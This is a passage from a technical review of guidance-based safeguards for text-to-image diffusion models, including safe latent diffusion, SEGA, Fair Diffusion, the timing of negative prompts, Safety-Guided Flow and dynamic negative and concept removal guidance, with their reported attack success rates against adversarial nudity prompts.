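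Like a fixed warm-up, exact negation gives a rare concept little weight at the start. But a fixed warm-up also delays suppression when the prompt explicitly asks for the concept, which is when suppression is most needed.

Momentum is meant to make up for the delay. The sampler keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share m of it to the current one:

γ = μ · (ε(n) − ε(∅)) + mν

After each step, safe latent diffusion updates its momentum ν, a running average of the safety term γ, to βν + (1 − β)γ. A larger β makes the average change more slowly. The updates also run during warm-up, when the safety term doesn't yet affect the image. If the safety concept keeps pushing an element of the latent in the same direction, that element therefore gets a strong correction as soon as warm-up ends. Pushes in alternating directions largely cancel. Schramowski and colleagues consider momentum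 most useful when the unwanted content fills much of the picture.

Under this formula, momentum can enlarge the safety term. If the first part of the term has the same value g at every step, the whole term approaches g/(1 − m). At Medium, where m is 0.3, the limit is 1.43 times g, and the running average nearly reaches that value within the 10 warm-up steps. At Strong, where m is 0.5, the limit is twice g. The element in the example would then have a safety term of 0.010, which cancels the prompt's contribution and leaves the prediction at 0.010.

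The cap on μ therefore doesn't cap the whole safety term. As m approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, which may be why Schramowski and colleagues saw significant artefacts in example images when m was above 0.5. The threshold also doesn't apply to momentum, which keeps pushing an element that passed earlier even after it stops passing. At the Strong setting, this push fades by 15% per step.

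### The safety concept and the four settings

The default safety concept is a list of 20 terms that begins with "hate" and ends with "cruelty". Grouped by subject, it covers

- hostility: hate, harassment, humiliation and cruelty;
- injury: violence, brutality, harm, suffering, blood and suicide;
- sexual and obscene content: "sexual", nudity, obscene gestures and bodily fluids;
- crime: weapons, theft, vandalism, drug use, child abuse and "illegal activity" in general.

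According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the text describing unsafe concepts in the released software starts with "an image showing", and an operator can read and edit it through a single property.

One text yields one prediction, so all 20 terms share a single direction at each step. This may be a poor compromise. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computed a separate direction for each category of harm by subtracting the prediction for the user's prompt from the prediction for the harmful text. The directions for different categories diverged throughout denoising, for both sexual and violent prompts. This suggests that the best direction for removing blood differs from the best one for removing nudity, though the comparison used a three-dimensional projection and doesn't by itself show that a combined list suppresses less. *Detect and Guide* (2025) applies SLD's guidance with three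 separate safety concepts to remove nudity, blood and weapons from the same image.

Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings of increasing strength.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s | Threshold λ | Momentum share m | Momentum memory β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

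The released software uses the Medium values by default. Papers that report using "SLD" without naming a setting may have used quite different amounts of suppression, which matters when comparing their results.

The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may suppress nudity in clearly pornographic images while leaving it in an oil painting. For nude images, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add more clothing, such as a dress. The model adds these clothes because they are likely in images similar to the original, not because the safety term specifies them.

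Unlike the other three settings, Max has a scale, threshold and warm-up that all lie outside the ranges Schramowski and colleagues recommend. With a threshold of 1.0, practically every element is active, and without a warm-up the suppression begins immediately. The result is close to Liu and colleagues' formula with momentum added. In one illustrated run, Max produced no inappropriate content at any stage of denoising. Schramowski and colleagues still recommend adding an output filter in sensitive applications, such as those for children.

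### The case against using a negative prompt

SLD runs the network a third time at every step, while putting the safety concept in the negative prompt requires no extra run. Schramowski and colleagues give three reasons to use SLD anyway.

"Safe Latent Diffusion: Mitigating Inappropriate Degeneration in Diffusion Models" describes two advantages of SLD over negative prompts. First, SLD gives more control, with separate settings for how much to suppress, where, and from which step, while the strength of a negative prompt depends on the guidance scale. Second, the milder SLD settings can keep the original image's composition, whereas a negative prompt always produced images that differed significantly from the original. The paper notes that Max, the strongest SLD setting, often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does, as the formulas predict.

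Some of this advantage may come from the warm-up rather than the separate term, since an operator could also switch on a negative prompt after 10 steps. The researchers also say that negative prompts suppress less than SLD, but in their test on I2P, a negative prompt did about as well as SLD's Medium setting and better than its Weak setting.

Their third reason is that users rely on negative prompts to improve their images, and would lose that option if the operator took over the field for safety. An operator could append the safety concept to whatever the user writes, but the model might then fail to suppress some of what the combined prompt lists. This is probably the hardest of the three problems to work around.

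### Semantic guidance

Semantic guidance (SEGA) turns the safety term into a general editing tool. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*, call SLD complex and argue that a better understanding of the numbers in the noise predictions allows a simpler rule. They found that the values of ε(n) − ε(∅) follow a roughly normal distribution, with most elements close to zero and a few far out in the tails. Changing only the elements in the tails, between 1 and 5% of the total, was enough for most edits. To remove a concept, SEGA uses

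ε(∅) + w(ε(c) − ε(∅)) − η · M · (ε(n) − ε(∅))

where M is 1 for the elements in which ε(n) − ε(∅) is largest in absolute size and 0 for all others. Suppose the difference takes the values 0.002, −0.030, 0.005, 0.010 and −0.004 in five elements, and SEGA keeps the largest fifth. Only the second element changes. With η = 5, its prediction rises by 0.150.

SEGA keeps SLD's separate term, warm-up and momentum, but it changes the other parts:

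- It selects elements by rank, so the operator sets the share of the latent to edit instead of a fixed threshold.
- It uses absolute size, which removes the mirror-image problem in SLD's rule.
- A constant weight replaces the capped scale.
- The term is outside the guidance brackets, so raising w no longer strengthens the suppression.
- Changing the minus sign to a plus adds the concept.
- Several concepts can each have their own term, weight and warm-up.

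Semantic guidance can add one concept while subtracting another. With the prompt "a portrait of a king", for example, subtracting "male" and adding "female" produces a queen. Someone could also use the method to generate unsafe images by adding an unsafe concept instead of subtracting it, a risk that both research teams acknowledge.

A drawback of SEGA's selection rule is that it compares the safety concept only with the empty prompt, whereas SLD compares it, however crudely, with the user's prompt. If SEGA is set to edit the top 5% of elements, it edits 5% of them at every active step, whether or not the image shows any trace of the concept. Brack and colleagues show an example in which the selected elements closely matched the area where a pair of glasses appeared, but that edit was adding the glasses, so it doesn't show what the rule selects when there is nothing to remove.

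Semantic guidance was tested on 250 faces generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5, by editing ten attributes such as glasses, beards and smiles. Human raters judged the results, because a classifier with over 95% accuracy on real photographs fell below 20% on the generated ones for some attributes. Adding an attribute succeeded in 95% of cases and removing one in 92%. The removal figure is less certain because it covers 420 cases, compared with 1,922 for adding, and only 6 of the original faces had glasses to remove. Beards, baldness and grey hair usually became much less pronounced, but in about 10% of images they didn't disappear entirely.

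Removing whole objects from a scene was much harder. SEGA succeeded in 30% of cases and composable diffusion in 35%. Raters counted an attempt as a failure if part of the targeted content remained, which is also a sensible way to judge a safety method. SEGA's clear advantages were in combining edits, where it succeeded in 80% of cases compared with 35% for composable diffusion, and in preserving the rest of the image. Raters found SEGA's results closer to the original in 83% of comparisons and composable diffusion's closer in 13%.

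Combining edits is useful for safety because operators usually want to suppress more than one concept. In one test, Brack and colleagues added glasses, a smile, curls and a beard to a face at once, and all four edits succeeded in 91% of images. With a second set of edits, which removed a smile and added make-up, a hat and a female appearance, all four succeeded in 76%. They argue that a single negative prompt listing several concepts can miss one of them. The same objection applies to SLD's list of 20 terms.

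Each concept adds one run of the network per step to the two that ordinary guidance needs, so four edits take six runs. Reusing a concept's saved direction would avoid the extra runs, but this worked only when the new image started from the same noise and had a similar composition.

SEGA can also suppress inappropriate content, as SLD was designed to do. With SLD's safety concepts, it lowered the share of I2P images flagged as inappropriate from 38% to 11% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 38% to 15% on DeepFloyd-IF, which generates pixels directly. Brack and colleagues chose the parameters to produce results similar to SLD's Strong setting, so the test shows that SEGA's simpler rule can match SLD and also works on a different type of model. It can't show which method suppresses more for the same amount of change to the image.

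### Changing who appears in an image

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) applies SEGA to demographic bias, such as Stable Diffusion's tendency to show firefighters as white men. The aim is a certain mix of people across many images. A safeguard that suppresses a concept everywhere is unsuitable for this, because no single image of a male firefighter is unsafe.

Fair Diffusion keeps a lookup table of prompts with known biases. When a user asks for a firefighter, the sampler randomly either adds "female person" and subtracts "male person" or does the reverse, with equal odds. It does this without checking what the model would have drawn. An operator who wants a 70/30 split can change the odds to match. The added concept also specifies what should replace the subtracted one, which SLD does not do.

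Friedrich and colleagues tested this on more than 150 occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of a …". They generated 250 images per occupation, once with plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 and once with their method, using the same starting noise for both. An automatic classifier labelled each face as male or female. They counted an occupation as fair if between 46% and 54% of its faces were labelled female.

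The Fair Diffusion study divided the occupations into two groups, according to whether men or women were more common in the matching training images. The median occupation in each group was outside the fair range with plain Stable Diffusion and inside it with Fair Diffusion. Individual occupations still varied, partly by chance. With 250 images per occupation, flipping a fair coin for each image would put nearly one occupation in five outside the range. There were also real failures, such as "dishwasher", for which the model often generated the machine.

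The study also suggests why correcting the training data might not be enough. The researchers compared the generated faces with 1.8 million training images of the same occupations. Stable Diffusion amplified the imbalance between men and women in 56% of occupations, matched it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. These figures depend on CLIP, which the team used to find the training images and which has its own gender biases.

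The method is also limited by its classifier, which recognises only two genders, and by the model, which gave unreliable results for instructions about non-binary people, probably because it has learned little about them. The lookup table covers only biases that someone has already identified. Friedrich and colleagues leave it to users and society to decide which mix is fair. *FairGen* (2025), a later method with the same aim, also accepts any target distribution and doesn't define fairness. Someone could use the same controls to make the stereotypes worse.

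## Controlled experiments: when a negative prompt takes effect

Safe latent diffusion uses a warm-up on the assumption that suppression can wait until the image has its overall composition. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested when a negative prompt takes effect and what happens if it acts too early or too late. They generated all their images with Stable Diffusion 2 in 30 steps. Their targets were everyday objects such as glasses, potted plants and ceiling fans, not unsafe content.

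### Finding the target

The researchers extracted a cross-attention map for each word, much as Tang and colleagues did, but kept the maps from different steps separate instead of adding them up. In one example with a picture of a woman, the word "glasses" attended to her head within the first four steps when it was part of the user's prompt, but didn't attend to the right place until step 8 when it was a negative prompt. The negative prompt "rusty" likewise attended to a coin only once the coin had formed.

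The delay occurs because guidance runs the network separately on the positive and negative prompts, and the two runs share only the noisy latent. The run for "glasses" never receives the word "woman", so it can't place glasses on a face until the latent contains something like a face.

To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues divided the size of the negative word's attention map by the size of the map for the most closely related word in the user's prompt. For "glasses", the related word was "woman". They used 10 prompt pairs and averaged over 10 starting noises.

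- For nouns, the ratio began near 1, peaked at step 5 and then fell. The researchers' reading is that the negative run at first tries to draw the object in the middle of the picture, then picks up the real layout from the latent, and finally has nothing left to attend to because the object is disappearing.
- For adjectives, the ratio began below 1 and levelled off around step 10. A quality such as "ugly" needs an object to attach to, and it stays relevant for as long as the object is there.

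The critical step is their name for the point where the negative word starts to act on its target. The ratio measures this only indirectly, because it can rise when the other word's map shrinks, and the size of a map doesn't show whether the attention is in the right place. Better evidence comes from switching the negative prompt on and off, as described below.

### Removal by cancellation

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object by first predicting the same object in the same place, and that the subtraction then cancels the two predictions.

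In the earlier example of one position in the latent, guidance at w = 7.5 turned predictions of 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with it into 0.95. Suppose the difference between the two predictions comes from a potted plant that is starting to form. As long as the negative run hasn't found the plant, it also predicts about 0.20 there, and the result stays at 0.95. Once it finds the plant and predicts 0.30, the result is

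7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.30 = 0.30

Only the amplification cancels, as it does when the prompt and the negative text are identical. The result falls further only if the negative run predicts the plant more strongly than the user's prompt does. If the negative run's prediction is 0.32, the result is 0.17, slightly below the prediction without any prompt. The negative run is more likely to exceed the prompt's prediction when the plant is an incidental detail than when the user asked for it.

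The evidence for cancellation comes from comparing successful and failed removals. In a picture where the negative prompt removed a potted plant, its attention settled on the plant between steps 4 and 7. In a picture where the removal failed, the attention didn't reach the right corner until step 8, when the plant was almost complete, and only fine details changed. This fits the hypothesis, but the examples were selected, and something else, such as the plant's prominence, could have caused both the late attention and the failure.

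### Reverse activation

A negative prompt can also produce the object it names. Ban and colleagues show two cases in which the object was absent without a negative prompt but appeared when one was applied for only the first few steps. With "glasses" as the negative prompt, three steps were enough to put glasses in the finished picture, but they didn't appear when the prompt stayed on longer. The researchers call this reverse activation and explain it with two effects.

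In the inducing effect, a negative prompt can cause the object it names to appear while the prompt is on. Plain backgrounds and clear objects are both common in training images, but blurry, half-formed objects are rare. An image of empty sky therefore tends to stay empty, because the sampler would have to pass through improbable images to reach a tower. A negative prompt for "tower" can push it through them. Subtracting tower-like features from a uniform sky leaves a tower-shaped pattern, just as adding them would, and the network may treat the pattern as the beginnings of a tower. Its prediction for the user's prompt then starts to include a tower, even though that prompt doesn't mention one.

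The momentum effect concerns what happens afterwards. Noise predictions change little from one step to the next, so the pull towards the tower continues after the negative prompt is switched off. Nothing opposes it any more, and the tower appears. (The momentum setting in safe latent diffusion is unrelated.)

Ban and colleagues tested the inducing effect on five prompt pairs with 10 starting noises each. They recorded the predictions for the user's prompt with the negative prompt active and with an empty prompt in its place, then measured each one's component in the direction of the prediction for the negative text. This component was larger when the negative prompt was active. For the momentum effect, they compared predictions at consecutive steps and found a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% in the first 25 steps.

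Neither measurement is very specific. A noise prediction is mostly an estimate of the noise in the latent, so predictions for different prompts and neighbouring steps are bound to be similar. A stricter test would first subtract the prediction for the empty prompt and follow only what the word contributes. The evidence for reverse activation is therefore stronger than the evidence for its explanation, and with only two illustrated cases it is hard to say how common it is. It would be a serious failure in a safeguard, because a negative prompt for "nudity" applied briefly could add nudity to an image that would have been harmless.

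### Steps 5 to 15 compared with all steps

The most direct timing experiment varied the step at which the negative prompt started and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. That number follows a U shape and is lowest when the prompt starts around step 5. In one example, a negative prompt starting at step 1 needed about 10 steps, while one starting at step 6 needed about 4. Both removed the object at about step 10, so the first five steps seem to have contributed almost nothing. Starting after step 11 didn't remove the object.

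Based on this, Ban and colleagues chose steps 5 to 15 as their default window and compared it with a negative prompt active at all 30 steps. They took 1,000 captions from each of six datasets and generated images from each caption with five different starting noises. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, listed the objects in the images. The researchers then generated the images again with a listed object as the negative prompt, and GPT-4V judged whether the object was gone. Human raters did a separate evaluation.

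The caption of the results table appears to swap two columns. It assigns the average removal rate of 54.2% to the negative prompt at all steps and 63.5% to the limited window. But the table also reports the limited window's rate divided by the all-steps rate, with an average of about 85%. Dividing 54.2 by 63.5 gives 85%, while dividing 63.5 by 54.2 gives 117%. The same holds for each of the six datasets and for the human ratings. The text also describes the limited window as having a slight cost in removals, which would make no sense if it removed more. The corrected results are:

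| | Steps 5–15 | All 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Object removed, judged by GPT-4V | 54.2% | 63.5% |
| Object removed, judged by humans | 65.1% | 80.4% |

The limited window leaves the object in place more often, by about a quarter in GPT-4V's count and nearly 80% in the human count, but it preserves more of the picture. GPT-4V judged its image closer to the original in 82.8% of comparisons, and human raters did so in 88.5%. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, since the score includes images that still contain the object, which are naturally closer to the original.

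This is probably a good tradeoff for someone tidying up a picture, but a safety operator would usually prefer the higher removal rate. Even applying the negative prompt at every step left more than a third of the objects in place, according to GPT-4V.

### Safety-Guided Flow: repulsion from unsafe images

In Ban and colleagues' tests, the first few steps were useless at best, but Kim, Kim and Park (2026) conclude in *Safety-Guided Flow* that these steps matter most. Their method pushes the image away from a stored set of unsafe images instead of using a negative prompt. For nudity, the set was 515 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from I2P prompts and NudeNet had scored above 0.6.

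At each active step, the sampler computes z, the network's current estimate of the finished image. It measures how similar z is to each unsafe image y by

exp(−‖z − y‖² / 2b²)

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 with distance. The width b sets how quickly it falls. The sampler then replaces z with

z + g · (2/b²) · K · (z − ȳ)

where g is the guidance strength, K is the average similarity to the unsafe images, and ȳ is their average weighted by similarity, so that the nearest ones count most. The expression is the gradient of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of samples. Kim and colleagues show that two earlier methods, Safe Denoiser and Shielded Diffusion, apply closely related pushes.

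With a single unsafe image and b = 1, the push is 1.21g at a distance of 1 and 0.07g at a distance of 3. In the earlier one-dimensional example, by contrast, the push from a negative prompt with a constant weight grows with distance. The published code, however, resets the width from the distances to the nearest unsafe images, so that their similarity is always around 0.05. The push then only halves when the distance doubles, and a harmless image still receives some of it.

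### The argument for a critical window

Kim and colleagues justify early guidance with control-barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots away from obstacles. Let h be a safety margin that is positive for safe images, negative for unsafe ones and zero on the boundary. Near the boundary, they make two assumptions. The push raises h by at least k per unit of guidance strength, and the model's own movement changes h at a rate of at most L·|h|. They then derive

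dh/ds ≥ L·h + k·g(s)

where s runs from pure noise to the finished image. If L is constant, solving this up to a deadline T gives

h(T) ≥ e^(LT) · h(0) + k ∫ e^(L(T − s)) · g(s) ds

with the integral running from 0 to T. The factor e^(L(T − s)) works like compound interest. With L = 2 and T = 1, a unit of guidance at the very start counts 7.4 times as much as a unit at the deadline, and a unit halfway counts 2.7 times as much. For a fixed total amount of guidance, earlier is therefore better. After the deadline the guidance can stop, provided that the unguided model keeps safe images safe, which is another assumption.

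The derivation has a gap because the bound on the model's own movement gives the inequality above only for unsafe images, where h is negative. For safe images, the same bound allows the model to drift back towards the boundary at a rate of L·h, and an early push would then fade instead of growing. The conclusion therefore also requires the assumption that the model moves safe images farther from the boundary.

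Kim and colleagues defend the bound by arguing that an image near the unsafe region must be almost finished, at a stage when the model changes it little. If so, the assumption has little bearing on the first steps, which the theorem is meant to favour. They acknowledge that their proof relies on the push pointing in roughly the ideal direction near the boundary. The theorem also doesn't give the deadline, so the evidence for a particular window comes from the experiments.

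### Experiments with Safety-Guided Flow

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and three collections of adversarial prompts for nudity. Kim and colleagues added their method to safe latent diffusion and to SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embedding, and kept it active for the first 40% of generation. They counted an attack as successful if NudeNet gave the image a nudity probability above 0.6.

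| Attack success rate | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| Safe latent diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| Safe latent diffusion + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |

The reductions are large, but 42% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still got past the method and SAFREE combined. On ordinary COCO captions, adding the method to SAFREE lowered the CLIP score slightly, from 30.98 to 30.36, and improved FID from 25.3 to 23.7.

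These results show that the method helps, not that its timing is right. For that, Kim and colleagues varied the window in three ways, each time with SAFREE as the base:

- They kept the strength per step constant and extended the window from the start towards the end.
- They extended the window but reduced the strength, so that the total guidance stayed the same.
- They moved a window of fixed length to later steps.

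All three had the lowest attack success rate when guidance covered the first 20% or 40% of the process. Moving the window later weakened the protection, as the theorem predicts. Extending the window at constant strength also weakened it, even though this only adds guidance. In some example images, nudity disappeared with a short window and came back with a longer one. The researchers suggest that prolonged guidance makes the denoising unstable and can leave samples stuck in unsafe regions.

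Overly strong guidance may explain part of this. The window tests started from a guidance strength of 0.03, 20 times the 0.0015 in the main test. Longer windows still did worse when total guidance was equal, which partly addresses this concern, but the result would be more convincing at the strength the method uses.

Other tests in the same paper support stopping guidance early, mainly because this better preserves image quality. Kim and colleagues pushed Stable Diffusion 3 away from existing photographs to make its output more varied. FID was 29.8 without this guidance, 36.8 with it throughout the process, and 31.8 when they stopped it after the first 22%.

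In a test on memorisation, they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced its training images, then used those images as the set to avoid. The 95th-percentile similarity between generated and training images fell from 0.437 to 0.317 when guidance was applied for almost all of generation. It fell to 0.338 when guidance was applied only for the first 20%, according to the appendix. (The main text gives 0.328 for early stopping, but the appendix lists that figure for a window twice as long.) FID was much better with the shorter window (32.4 compared with 43.1). The longer window therefore suppressed memorisation slightly more but damaged the images. Ban and colleagues found the same tradeoff, but the nudity results were different.

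### The two windows on one scale

The two studies number their steps differently, so the table gives timings as the share of denoising completed, assuming evenly spaced steps. It also includes the Medium setting of safe latent diffusion for comparison.

| | Steps | Share of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to negative nouns peaks | 5 of 30 | 13–17% |
| Attention to negative adjectives levels off | about 10 of 30 | about 30–33% |
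| Default window of Ban and colleagues | 5–15 of 30 | 13–50% |
| Best windows of Kim and colleagues | 1–10 or 1–20 of 50 | 0–20% or 0–40% |
| Safe latent diffusion, Medium | 11–50 of 50 | 20–100% |

The studies agree fairly well about when suppression stops being useful. A negative prompt that began after step 11 of 30 (37% of the way through) no longer removed objects, and Safety-Guided Flow gained nothing from continuing past 40%. This fits earlier theoretical work that Koulischer and colleagues cite, in which denoising is uneven and includes brief moments that determine which outcome the image will have. Guidance applied after the relevant moment can only adjust details.

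Ban and colleagues recommend leaving out roughly the first 13% of steps, while Kim and colleagues found that moving their window away from the start weakened the protection. Differences in method probably explain much of this disagreement. A negative prompt depends on attention locating the object, which takes several steps. Safety-Guided Flow compares the whole predicted image with stored images, so it can act before any object has a definite location. The targets also differ, since glasses are a detail in a portrait, whereas nudity often determines the composition of the whole picture. Finally, Ban and colleagues treat a changed background as a drawback, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

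Medium's warm-up skips the first 20% of the process, which is the shortest of the windows that worked best for Safety-Guided Flow. This strengthens the earlier concern about warm-ups on prompts that ask for nudity, but it doesn't prove that the warm-up is a mistake, because safe latent diffusion subtracts a text prediction and may have the same delay as a negative prompt.

Reverse activation raises the question of whether early-only guidance could add nudity to images from harmless prompts. The glasses appeared when the negative prompt ended after 3 of 30 steps, before the critical step. The shortest of the best windows for Safety-Guided Flow corresponds to 6 of 30 steps, just after the critical step, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Kim and colleagues tested how the window affects nudity only on adversarial prompts, which mostly yield nudity anyway. For harmless prompts,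 where reverse activation would show up, they report FID and CLIP scores, neither of which detects added nudity.

### Later work and newer models

Later papers have mostly built on these findings without repeating the measurements. *VSF* (2025) describes research on negative guidance that changes during generation as "very limited" and lists three studies, including Ban and colleagues'. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) assumes the inducing and momentum effects and uses them to push a model towards unusual designs. *SP-Guard* (2025) applies safety guidance mainly in the early steps, citing an observation that text has most of its influence there.

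A more recent result supports the importance of timing but doesn't identify the best window. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a procedure to SAFREE that determines the correction at each step, its strength and when to release it. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, the full method had an attack success rate of 16.7%. Replacing the stage that controls strength and release with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate to 49.2%, the largest increase among five such replacements. Because this stage controls both strength and timing, the test can't separate their effects. The paper's attack success rates for Safety-Guided Flow aren't an independent replication of Kim and colleagues' results, because they match those results to the third decimal and follow the benchmark code Kim and colleagues released.

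The evidence on when to apply a negative prompt still comes largely from one study of everyday objects on Stable Diffusion 2. It used 10 prompt pairs for the attention measurements and 5 for the inducing effect. The window tests for nudity used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an even older model.

Negative prompts fail on some newer models. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 drawing a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear despite a negative prompt for it. The user's prompt also named the animal, saying that it "cannot be seen anywhere". Both runs therefore predict the same animal, so cancellation would be weak. The pictures are selected failures and the timing didn't vary, so they don't show whether the critical step comes earlier or later in these models.

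## Methods that set the strength from the model's own predictions

Limiting guidance to a window of steps still gives every request the same weight, which can be too strong for a harmless request and too weak for an adversarial one. Koulischer and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for a medieval feast with the negative prompt "Kids playing football", and the people at the feast disappeared even though the negative prompt had nothing to do with the scene. In the tests in *Concept Removal Guidance*, a fixed weight still let through 45% of the adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion. Changing the weight to reduce one of these problems makes the other worse.

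The methods in this section set the guidance strength by comparing the network's prediction for the user's prompt with its prediction for the unwanted concept. If the two are similar, the image is probably heading towards that concept and needs a strong correction. Otherwise it needs little or none. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the similarity and how they turn it into a correction.

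### Dynamic negative guidance

Exact negation, derived earlier, requires a weight equal to the odds that the current image shows the unwanted concept. Dynamic negative guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, estimates this probability during generation. It starts from a guess p, which was 1% in the experiments on photographs and on text prompts, and does the following at every step:

1. Convert p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply them by an overall scale to get the weight η.
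2. Subtract η(ε(n) − ε(∅)) from the prediction without a prompt and take the denoising step, which includes a little fresh noise.
3. Compare the new latent z with two forecasts of where it would land on average: m(∅) for images in general and m(n) for images of the unwanted concept.
4. Raise p if z is closer to m(n), and lower it if z is closer to m(∅).

The last two moves follow from Bayes' rule. The fresh noise is normally distributed with variance σ², so the update is

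log p ← log p + (‖z − m(∅)‖² − ‖z − m(n)‖²) / 2σ²

Suppose a latent is a single number, the model forecasts 0 for images in general and 0.2 for the unwanted concept, and σ = 0.2. If the latent turns out to be 0.3, its squared distances from the two forecasts are 0.09 and 0.01, so the update adds 0.08/0.08 = 1 to the logarithm of p. This multiplies p by 2.7, raising it from 1% to 2.7%. If the latent turns out to be −0.1, the update subtracts 1 and p falls from 1% to 0.37%.

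A real latent has thousands of numbers, and their contributions add up, so p can change sharply from one step to the next. It also falls faster than it rises. A model of cats denoises a truck badly, which makes p drop sharply, but a model of all images denoises cats well, so p rises only slowly when a cat is forming. Koulischer and colleagues therefore multiply the difference in squared distances by a factor of about 0.2, which they call the temperature, and add a small constant that raises p slightly when the two forecasts are similar. They also keep p between a minimum and a maximum, because the odds become infinite when p reaches 1.

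With text prompts, the prediction for the user's prompt replaces ε(∅), so the method checks whether the latent fits the unwanted text better than it fits the user's prompt.

The researchers first tested the tracking on the one-dimensional mixtures described earlier. Across 100,000 samples generated without guidance, the average estimate closely followed the average true value, both for samples that ended up in the unwanted peak and for those that didn't.

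They then removed one class at a time from two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs in ten classes). The prediction for the unwanted concept came from a separate model trained only on that class. They varied the strength of each method and measured the share of forbidden images that remained and how evenly the other nine classes appeared. For all four classes they tried in each collection, dynamic negative guidance kept the other classes more even than a constant weight or safe latent diffusion did when few forbidden images remained. But after they removed the digit 0, the model still drew too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s.

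When suppression was weak, with about 3% of images still showing the forbidden class, down from 10%, safe latent diffusion with a low threshold had a better FID than either rival on airplanes. Koulischer and colleagues attribute this to its separate weight for each element of the latent, which lets it remove local details. Dynamic negative guidance uses one weight for the whole latent and has no comparable way to limit a change to part of the picture.

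The test with text prompts was much smaller. It used five prompts that usually produce certain objects without naming them, such as a prompt for an English breakfast, which tends to produce eggs and sausages. For each prompt, the researchers generated 32 images with a related negative prompt ("Egg, sausage") and 32 with an unrelated one ("The view of a skyline"), and measured how similar they were to the unguided images. When dynamic negative guidance and a constant weight changed the images equally with the related negative prompt, dynamic negative guidance changed them less with the unrelated one, because its estimate fell towards zero.

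A safeguard needs to behave this way on harmless requests, but the evidence is limited. Koulischer and colleagues chose the settings separately for each prompt and acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the unwanted object was gone. None of the five prompts concerned unsafe content. The weight also peaked at different moments for different prompts, so there may be no fixed window of steps that suits every request.

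### Problems with the odds

*Concept Removal Guidance* raises two objections to this method. One is the instability of the odds near 1, described earlier. The other is that open-ended text has no clear complement. On CIFAR10, an image that isn't an airplane belongs to one of nine other classes, but "not nudity" covers nearly everything a person could draw, and its boundary is vague. The researchers argue that the estimate then tends to stay at moderate values, which leaves the weight close to zero.

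The second objection is better understood as being about estimation. Exact negation requires only the probability of the concept, not a model of everything outside it, and that probability is well defined once someone has decided what counts as nudity. But estimating it depends entirely on predicting what the latent would look like if the concept were present, and a vague prompt makes that prediction poor.

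The tests support the claim that the estimate is hard to control. With a temperature of 0.5, raising the overall scale from 1 to 10 weakened suppression, increasing the attack success rate on one collection of adversarial prompts from 52% to 64%. The update formula may explain this. Guidance moves the latent away from m(n), so the next comparison lowers p. With a weight of η, the average drop in log p is 1 + 2η times as large as without guidance. Very strong early guidance can therefore lower the estimate, and with it the weight, before the concept has formed. Koulischer and colleagues warn that a higher scale doesn't always produce a larger change.

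Raising the temperature suppressed unsafe content better, but it also saturated or blurred some harmless images. Capping the weight reduced this damage but weakened suppression. When the researchers lowered the cap from 100 to 50, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 14% to 39%. They had set the temperature to 1.5, although Koulischer and colleagues intended it to stay below 1, so the method worked here only at a setting well outside its original range.

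They also changed the method. Koulischer and colleagues use the prediction for the concept alone in place of a joint prediction for the prompt and the concept. The researchers who ran these tests found that this gave limited gains, so they approximated the joint prediction by ε(c) + ε(n) − ε(∅). Their results for "dynamic negative guidance" therefore come from this modified version.

### Concept removal guidance

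*Concept Removal Guidance* replaces the probability with a score called concept presence, and the odds with a threshold. At a single step, the score depends on

‖ε(c) − ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε(c) − ε(n)‖²

The first term measures how far the prediction with the prompt is from the prediction without one, and the second measures how far it is from the prediction for the unwanted concept. The score is high when the prompt has a strong effect and takes the image close to the concept. In the earlier example of one position in the latent, the predictions were 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 with it and 0.24 for the unwanted concept, so the score is 0.10² − 0.06² = 0.0064. If the prediction for the concept were 0.10, on the other side of the prediction without a prompt, the score would be 0.10² − 0.20² = −0.03.

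The formula is derived from the average of log p(n|x) over the images x that the prompt produces. Bayes' rule turns this average into a difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first compares the prompt's images with images in general, and the second compares the prompt's images with images of the concept. For a diffusion model, each divergence is the squared distance between two noise predictions, taken as a weighted average over the diffusion steps.

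The derivation drops a constant, the logarithm of the concept's overall frequency. Presence is therefore not a probability, and operators have to find a threshold by experiment.

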